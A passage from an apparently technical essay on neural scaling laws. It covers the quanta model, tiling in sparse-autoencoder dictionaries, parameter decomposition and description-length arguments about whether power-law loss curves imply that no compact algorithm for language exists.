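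- They also borrowed exponents of 0.07 and 0.34 from the scaling laws of language models. They call this highly speculative, since it assumes that features are quanta and that quanta explain the scaling law.

To estimate $\beta$, they trained autoencoders on artificial shapes. On hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, $\beta$ was only about 0.05, and the loss was still falling at 10,000 entries. With that $\beta$ and an $\alpha$ of 0.34, an autoencoder with ten times as many entries would find only about six times as many features. With an $\alpha$ of 0.07, the number of features would grow almost in proportion to the number of entries.

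The hollow spheres are probably unrealistic, because every point on them is the same distance from the centre, while real features fire with varying strength, as Engels and colleagues observed. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath let the distance vary, the loss levelled off at about two entries per dimension, one for each direction along each axis, so a six-dimensional shape would use about 12. They think this is probably the strongest argument against the problem arising in practice.

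The researchers also looked for tiling in real dictionaries. Entries that tile one shape finely should point in almost the same direction as their neighbours. For example, if 24 entries are evenly spaced on a circle, the cosine of the angle between neighbours is 0.97. In dictionaries for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, few entries had neighbours that close. Some of these dictionaries had between 10 and 100 such entries, but in the one they examined more closely, the neighbour of each was dead. Many of the live entries in these pairs fired on single digits or letters. A dictionary for an older image network had many more close pairs, though these may be duplicates.

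On this evidence, tiling is a real risk, but it hasn't been shown to cause the millions of entries in large dictionaries. Because of this risk, the number of entries a dictionary uses isn't necessarily the number of features in the model.

### Splitting the parameters instead

A quantum is a piece of computation, so the network's parameters may be a better place to look for it than its activations. Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed writing all of a network's parameters $\theta$ as a sum of components, each as large as the network itself:

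$$\theta = \sum_c P_c$$

There are infinitely many ways to split a list of numbers into a sum, so the method adds two conditions. A few components should be enough to reproduce what the network does on any given input, and each component should be as simple as possible. Together these conditions favour the shortest description of what the network computes on each input. A component can span several layers, which a dictionary for one layer's activations can't capture.

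The method recovered the correct components in toy networks whose mechanisms Braun and colleagues already knew, but it needed a lot of computing power and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the full-size components with much smaller pieces of individual weight matrices. Its method learns to predict which pieces each input needs, removes random amounts of the others, and checks that the output stays nearly the same. It could split somewhat larger networks, though these were still tiny compared with a language model.

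A method that isolates parameter components would suit the quanta model well. Gradient clustering groups examples but doesn't isolate the mechanism the network uses to predict them. A researcher could remove a parameter component and see which tokens the network predicts less accurately, which would directly measure how often the network uses it.

The toy results don't show that language models have such components, though, because the toy tasks were designed to produce separate mechanisms, as with multitask sparse parity. The number of components the method finds may also depend on how heavily it weighs simplicity against using few components, and that setting could matter as much as dictionary size does.

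### What would count as a count of parts

A method can return a list of parts even if the model has no discrete parts, so the length of the list means little by itself. If the parts are real, a dictionary or decomposition with room for ten times more of them should find about the same number, with the same boundaries. No published sparse autoencoder for a large language model has clearly met this test.

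The parts should also recur when someone trains the same kind of network again from different random starting values. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the quanta model predicts that a network with ten times as many parameters should contain ten times as many quanta, including nearly all of those in the smaller network. If the quanta changed completely from one size to the next, that would count against the model even if their number grew at the right rate.

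The list of parts must then account for the loss. Removing one part should raise the loss on the tokens that use it and barely change the loss on other tokens. The increases for all the parts that a smaller network lacks should add up to roughly the difference in loss between the two networks. This calculation would measure how often each part is used instead of inferring it from the scaling exponent, so the predicted slope could differ from the observed one.

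Counting a network's parts requires a separate rule for curves. If each short stretch of the line-length curve counts as a part, the total depends on how finely the method divides the curve. Counting the whole curve as one part gives a stable total, but each part then also needs a measure of how precisely the network represents it, because two networks could both have the curve and still differ in how often they place line breaks correctly.

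## Does power-law scaling show that no compact algorithm exists?

Larger dictionaries keep finding rarer concepts, and larger networks keep lowering the loss a little further. These trends do not by themselves show that predicting text is an endless collection of small, unrelated tasks with no compact algorithm behind them. A loss curve describes how one kind of network performed after one kind of training, and a network can fail to find a short solution that exists.

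### What each account implies about the task

In the quanta model, each skill may be compact, as the rules of addition are, even though the list of skills keeps growing. The model's hypotheses don't exclude a short program that generates the whole list. Brill settles this question by assuming that the structure of a real-world task is arbitrarily complex. In that model, a useful target function may well be a collection of unrelated behaviours.

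The manifold account concerns the number of directions in which the data vary. This number does not affect the length of the formula for the function on the manifold. A function of 20 inputs can have a one-line formula, and a network may still approximate the function patch by patch without finding that formula.

A list of birthdays has no shorter form, but Hutter's learner would have the same error curve memorizing birthdays as it would if the answers followed a simple rule, such as whether the item's number is odd or even. It would still get every new item wrong, so the exponent depends on how often the items occur, not on whether their answers are arbitrary.

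### A one-line formula with a power-law loss curve

Take the function $x^2$ between 0 and 1, and approximate it with $N$ straight pieces of equal width $s = 1/N$ that meet the curve at their ends. On the piece that starts at $x_0$, the line lies above the curve by

$$(x-x_0)(x_0+s-x)$$

The average of the square of this gap over the piece is $s^4/30$, so

$$L(N) = \frac{1}{30\,N^4}$$

Ten pieces give a squared error of about 3 in a million, and a hundred pieces give an error 10,000 times smaller. On log-log axes, the error plotted against the number of pieces is a straight line that continues indefinitely, even though a single multiplication solves the task exactly.

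A ReLU network isn't even forced to follow this line. Let $t(x)$ be the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval and falls back to 0 on the second half, and let $t_j$ be the result of applying it $j$ times in a row. Then

$$x^2 \approx x - \sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{t_j(x)}{4^j}$$

is exactly the approximation with $2^m$ straight pieces. Each extra term costs one more layer with a few units and doubles the number of pieces, so the squared error falls by a factor of 16 per layer. That is an exponential decline in the number of parameters. With 10 layers the network gets 1,024 pieces, for which a network that places its pieces one by one needs about a thousand units. The same function, learned by the same type of network, can therefore have a power-law curve or an exponential one, depending on which arrangement training finds.

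An exponent of 4 is much steeper than any measured on language, but Sharma and Kaplan's teacher networks provide a shallow example. When the teacher had 19 inputs, the students' loss fell with an exponent of about 0.30, so halving it took ten times as many parameters. Yet the teacher was a two-layer network of fixed size, and its parameters fully describe the task, however many examples it labels. A student that copied them would have no excess loss. A few lines of code that generate the random parameters would describe the teacher even more briefly.

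### Tasks of very different length

Each of the 500 parity subtasks of Michaud and colleagues uses one of 161,700 possible sets of three input bits, and specifying that set takes $\log_2 161{,}700 \approx 17$ bits. All 500 subtasks take about 8,700 bits, roughly a kilobyte, and if the sets are random, each new subtask adds another 17. Each subtask is extremely compact on its own, since 17 bits determine the answer for all $2^{100}$ possible inputs.

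Suppose that a short rule generates the sets, such as a random-number generator with a known starting value. A few lines of code then describe the whole task. The networks would very likely have the same loss curve as before, because their input identifies each subtask only by which of 500 control bits is on, so they cannot plug the subtask's number into a formula.

The random graph in Barkeshli and colleagues' main experiment has 53,292 edges among 8,192 nodes, and listing the edges takes about 570,000 bits, or nearly 11 bits per edge. If the edges are truly random, no shorter description exists, so here the power law occurs on an incompressible task.

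Incompressible tasks can also have loss curves that aren't power laws. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, trained models of various sizes on facts about individuals. When the frequencies of individuals followed a power law, the loss also fell as a power law, and more skewed frequencies gave a larger exponent. When all individuals were equally common, the loss stayed nearly flat until the model reached a critical size, then dropped sharply and levelled off.

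| Task | Length of the description | Loss as networks grow |
|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ with pieces placed one by one | one line | power law, exponent 4 |
| Random teacher with 19 inputs | the teacher's parameters | power law, exponent about 0.30 |
| 500 parities on random bits | about 8,700 bits | roughly a power law |
| 500 parities from a short rule | a few lines of code | probably the same |
| Walks on a random graph | about 570,000 bits | power law, exponent about 1.03 |
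| Facts about equally common individuals | the full list of facts | flat, then a sharp drop |

The results in the last two rows also conflict, since every move on the random graph was equally common and the loss still followed a power law. The two experiments differ in too many ways to say why. But nothing in the table makes it possible to predict the length of the description from the shape of the loss curve.

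### Missing one skill in every M

A network could also leave out part of the solution without any sign of it in the slope. Michaud has made this point about the quanta model. Suppose a network works its way down the list but never learns the quanta at ranks $M$, $2M$, $3M$ and so on. Since $p_{jM} = M^{-(\alpha+1)}p_j$, the use frequencies of all the skipped quanta add up to

$$\sum_{j=1}^{\infty} p_{jM} = M^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

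When the network has reached rank $n$, it lacks these skipped quanta and everything else beyond $n$. About one in $M$ of the quanta beyond $n$ is already in the skipped group, so only a fraction $1-1/M$ of the tail counts in addition:

$$L_n \approx a + (b-a)\,M^{-(\alpha+1)} + \left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent is still $\alpha$, but the constant in front of $n^{-\alpha}$ shrinks a little and the floor rises by $(b-a)M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The table shows the size of the effect for $\alpha = 0.35$, assuming that learning the entire list would remove 3 nats.

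| Quanta never learned | Rise in the floor (nats) | Slope above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| every second | 1.18 | $-0.35$ |
| every tenth | 0.13 | $-0.35$ |
| every hundredth | 0.006 | $-0.35$ |

The exponent would change only if the share of missed quanta changed steadily along the list. Missing each quantum at random with probability $1/M$ also leaves the exponent unchanged on average, but it raises the floor by a full $(b-a)/M$, because the most common quanta can then be missed too.

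So the missing skills would have to show up in the floor, and nobody knows the floor for language. Two fits to the same Chinchilla runs put it at 1.69 and 1.82 nats, and that 0.13-nat gap is as large as the effect of missing every tenth quantum. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that the entropy of natural language has no intrinsic definition, because there is no true generative model from which to compute it. Their small transformers gave a floor of 3.18 nats in one analysis and 2.80 in another, on the same collection of web text. Those values include whatever small transformers with short contexts never learn. Likewise, the floor fitted to large models includes whatever large models never learn, which might include a general algorithm.

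### Often used but hard to learn

The quanta model orders skills only by how often they are used, so it leaves out mechanisms that would help on a large share of the text but are very hard to find through training.

The parity task shows how late a network can learn a subtask that is both common and short to describe. Suppose one added subtask asks for the parity of 6 bits out of 100 and appears in a tenth of all inputs. There are about 1.2 billion possible sets of 6 bits, some 7,400 times as many as for 3 bits. If learning time is proportional to the number of possible sets and inversely proportional to frequency, a network will learn this subtask about as late as a three-bit subtask that appears once in 74,000 inputs. It will therefore learn the added subtask last, since the rarest of the other 500 appears about once in 19,000 inputs. The added subtask takes 30 bits to describe, against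 8,700 for the others together, and learning it would remove more loss per bit than learning most of them. A researcher who stopped training before the network learned it would mistake the 0.07 nats it contributes for irreducible loss.

If a network learns such a mechanism late in training, the loss should drop. Induction heads are useful throughout a text, and the loss curve shows a visible bump when they form, although this happens early in training. A later bump might be too small to see. A mechanism that saved half a nat on one token in fifty would lower the mean loss by 0.01 nats, which is about the typical error of the best formula that Xu and colleagues fitted to their runs. Smooth curves are therefore decent evidence that networks in the measured range of sizes learned no new mechanism worth about a tenth of a nat, but they give no information about mechanisms the networks never learned.

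We can't list the hard but widely useful mechanisms of language, because listing them would require knowing the solution. The argument only shows that a smooth loss curve would look the same whether or not such mechanisms exist.

### Counting the bits of a model

Description length puts all of this on one scale. To send a text to someone, we can send a model first and then the text in a code based on the model's predictions. Pan and colleagues write the total as

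$$K(M) + L_M(X)$$

where $K(M)$ is the length of the shortest program that specifies the model $M$ and $L_M(X)$ is the length of the text $X$ in the model's code. The second part is the loss in another unit. Lowering the loss by 0.01 nats per token on a trillion tokens saves about 14 billion bits, so it would pay for a model that takes up to 1.8 gigabytes more to describe. Even the best description of a very large corpus may therefore contain a very large model.

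The lowest possible loss for each model length is a curve that Andrei Kolmogorov introduced in 1974, the structure function:

$$h_X(m) = \min_{K(M)\,\le\, m}\;\bigl[-\log_2 P_M(X)\bigr]$$

Pan and colleagues describe $h_X$ as a theoretical lower bound on the scaling curves of all possible architectures. A trained model's loss therefore proves that some model of its size can do at least this well, but it doesn't rule out a much shorter model that does the same. If a compact algorithm for most of the task existed, $h_X$ would drop steeply at a small $m$, while the measured curve could go on falling slowly far above it. Nobody can measure the gap between the two curves, because $h_X$ can't be computed.

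Another mismatch is that scaling laws count parameters, while $h_X$ counts bits. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that a network could in principle store an entire corpus in a single weight. The paper proposes minimizing the length of the model plus the length of the data encoded with it. Standard training minimizes only the data's length, so it does not explicitly favor short models.

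### An ideal learner with a power law

In one setting, a power law does reflect an incompressible task. Pan and colleagues consider an ideal model that knows the true data distribution and is limited only by a memory of $C$ bits. The data consist of clusters of knowledge whose frequencies $p_k$ fall as $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$ (in the notation used here). Storing $m_k$ bits about cluster $k$ reduces the loss on it exponentially, to about $p_k\,b^{-m_k}$ for some constant $b$.

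The best plan equalizes the loss that is left on every stored cluster. If the model stores the first $n$ clusters, that gives $m_k = \log_b(p_k/p_n)$, and the total memory is

$$C = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_b\frac{p_k}{p_n} = (\alpha+1)\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log_b\frac{n}{k} \approx \frac{\alpha+1}{\ln b}\,n$$

Common clusters get more bits than rare ones, but the average per stored cluster is constant, so the number of stored clusters $n$ is proportional to $C$. The stored clusters contribute a loss of $n\,p_n$, which is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, and the remaining clusters contribute a loss that is also proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. The total loss therefore falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, as in the quanta model, and even an omniscient learner cannot do better.

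The result assumes that knowing one cluster reveals nothing about the others. If a rule connected them, the learner could store the rule instead of each cluster. So the theorem shows that an incompressible long tail produces a power law, but not that a power law implies such a tail.

Pan and colleagues also add a compact part to the data. A syntax model with a fixed number of parameters generates sentences, while the list of facts grows with the data. In their bound on the excess loss, the syntax term falls as $1/D$ and the term for facts as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$. With equal constants and $\alpha = 0.35$, at $D = 10{,}000$ sentences the syntax term is 0.0001 and the term for facts is 0.09. If the network learns a compact part early, that part soon adds almost nothing to the loss, and if the network never learns it, it becomes part of the loss floor. The compact part doesn't affect the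 slope at large scale in either case, so a tail would dominate the slope even if most of the ability to predict text came from the compact part.

### Memorizing or finding the rule

Under the two-part code, a rule for any single regularity also becomes shorter than a list of answers once there are enough examples, because the list grows with each example and the rule doesn't.

Division modulo 113 is division on a clock with 113 hours. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so storing it takes about 6.8 bits, and storing the full table of 12,656 answers takes about 86,000 bits. A 1,000-bit program that computes the answers would be shorter than a list of them once the list had more than about 150 entries. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained networks of many sizes on such tables. For several moduli, the smallest networks that answered both seen and unseen cases almost perfectly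 had slightly fewer parameters than storing the data would take. Gradient descent therefore found a solution slightly more compact than a list, but probably much longer than the shortest program.

Learning speed mattered as well as length. Some networks large enough to memorize the whole dataset still generalized without delay. A delay between fitting the training data and answering new cases correctly appeared at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than generalizing. A network first reaches the solution it learns faster, which can be the longer one.

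More data should favour learning a rule over memorizing, because it lengthens a list of memorized examples but not a rule. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) measured when networks learning modular arithmetic switched from memorizing to generalizing. Doubling the data made the switch come about 4 times sooner, while doubling the network's capacity made it come only about 1.2 times sooner. This is the direction description length predicts, but the paper leaves open whether the boundary between memorizing and generalizing can be derived from description length.

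A shared rule could greatly reduce the data needed to learn the parities. Specifying the rarest of the 500 subtasks separately takes 17 bits, so a learner needs at least 17 answers from it, which requires about 290,000 inputs overall. If a 200-bit rule generated all 500 parities, answers from every subtask would be evidence for that rule, and a learner that minimized description length could in principle identify it after a few hundred inputs. Neural networks are far less efficient even on one subtask. The network that Nam and colleagues studied needed about 800 examples to learn a single parity. We shouldn't expect such learners to find a rule that unifies hundreds of skills merely because it is short.

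### What a growing list would mean for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a trained network computes. The work this takes depends on how many different things there are to explain, and the three accounts differ greatly on that number.

A network that mostly memorizes would be fairly easy to understand. Once researchers knew how it stores and retrieves an item, they could treat the items as data and list them without explaining each one. A network that approximates a smooth function could be harder to understand, but the explanation might be shorter than the network. In the example of $x^2$, the slopes of the pieces are $1/N$, $3/N$, $5/N$ and so on. Anyone who wrote them down would see the pattern and recover the formula, even though the network doesn't use it.

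The costliest case is a growing list of skills that each work differently. If use frequencies fall as $k^{-1.35}$, which is what the quanta model infers from Chinchilla's corrected parameter exponent, the number of skills to study rises steeply with the share of uses the explanation should cover:

| Share of skill uses covered | Skills to understand |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 90% | about 400 |
| 99% | about 300,000 |
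| 99.9% | about 200 million |

Understanding a few hundred skills would explain most of what a network does, but it would be little help in ruling out a rare harmful behaviour, because a skill used once in ten million tokens has almost no effect on the loss.

These numbers depend on the assumption that the parts are unrelated. If many rare skills were variations on a common rule, one explanation would cover all of them. Researchers would then have reason to look for what the parts share before studying them one by one.

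### Forecasting new abilities

A scaling law forecasts the mean loss. To forecast an ability, we would also need to know where it lies on the list.

For plain facts, it seems possible to estimate how large a model must be to learn a fact from how often the fact appears in the training text. Pan and colleagues found that a model of a given size learned the facts above a certain frequency and failed on rarer ones, even when those appeared many times in training. Larger models had lower frequency thresholds. In the quanta model, ten times as many parameters lower the threshold by a factor of $10^{\alpha+1}$, or about 22 at $\alpha = 0.35$.

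Skills are a harder case. It is difficult to count how often text requires a skill, and the time to learn it also depends on its difficulty, which we usually discover only after some network has learned it. In the extreme case, current training never finds a widely useful mechanism. A new optimizer or architecture might find it, and the loss would then fall below a floor that every earlier curve had seemed to approach. Extrapolating those curves would not predict this.

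The loss can also fall more slowly than forecast. Sharma and Kaplan suggest that a data manifold may be shaped like a pancake, with extra dimensions so thin that only very large networks resolve them. Once a network's cells are narrower than the pancake is thick, the extra dimensions start to matter and the exponent shrinks. If a 12-dimensional manifold has 4 thin extra dimensions, the exponent under the $4/d$ rule falls from 0.33 to 0.25, and each halving of the excess loss takes 16 times as many parameters instead of 8.

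### How strong is the case for an irreducible tail?

Language contains arbitrary facts that no short program generates. Their frequencies are very uneven, with a long tail of rare facts, and Pan and colleagues use an ideal learner to show that such a tail forces a power law on any learner. Barkeshli and colleagues counted about 130 million different pairs of neighbouring tokens in a large collection of web text, and three quarters of them occurred five times or fewer. Different learners also get similar curves. Sharma and Kaplan note that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, scale much like transformers, with losses that differ only by a constant factor. A property of the text would easily explain this similarity. Brill argues that general learning methods have outperformed systems with built-in human knowledge partly because reality seems to have no limit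 to its complexity. If a compact algorithm for language existed, decades of attempts to write down the rules might have come closer to it.

Each of these points has a counterargument. Rare pairs of tokens don't have to be arbitrary, because a rule as short as "an adjective may precede a noun" produces millions of pairs that occur only once. LSTMs and transformers both learn by gradient descent from the same kind of token sequences, so they may miss the same patterns. Researchers' failure to write the algorithm by hand is some evidence that it is too long for a person to write, but a program of a few megabytes would also be far too long and still be tiny next to a large model. The measured exponents also change with the training recipe, which they shouldn't if an incompressible tail alone determined them.

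We would expect roughly the same shallow power law whether text had an irreducible tail of arbitrary facts or networks were slowly approximating a compact algorithm, so observing one is little evidence for either explanation over the other. The text itself provides better evidence for a tail, since it contains names, dates and birthdays that plainly have no shorter form. This shows that a tail exists, but not whether arbitrary facts make up a tenth of the remaining excess loss or nearly all of it.
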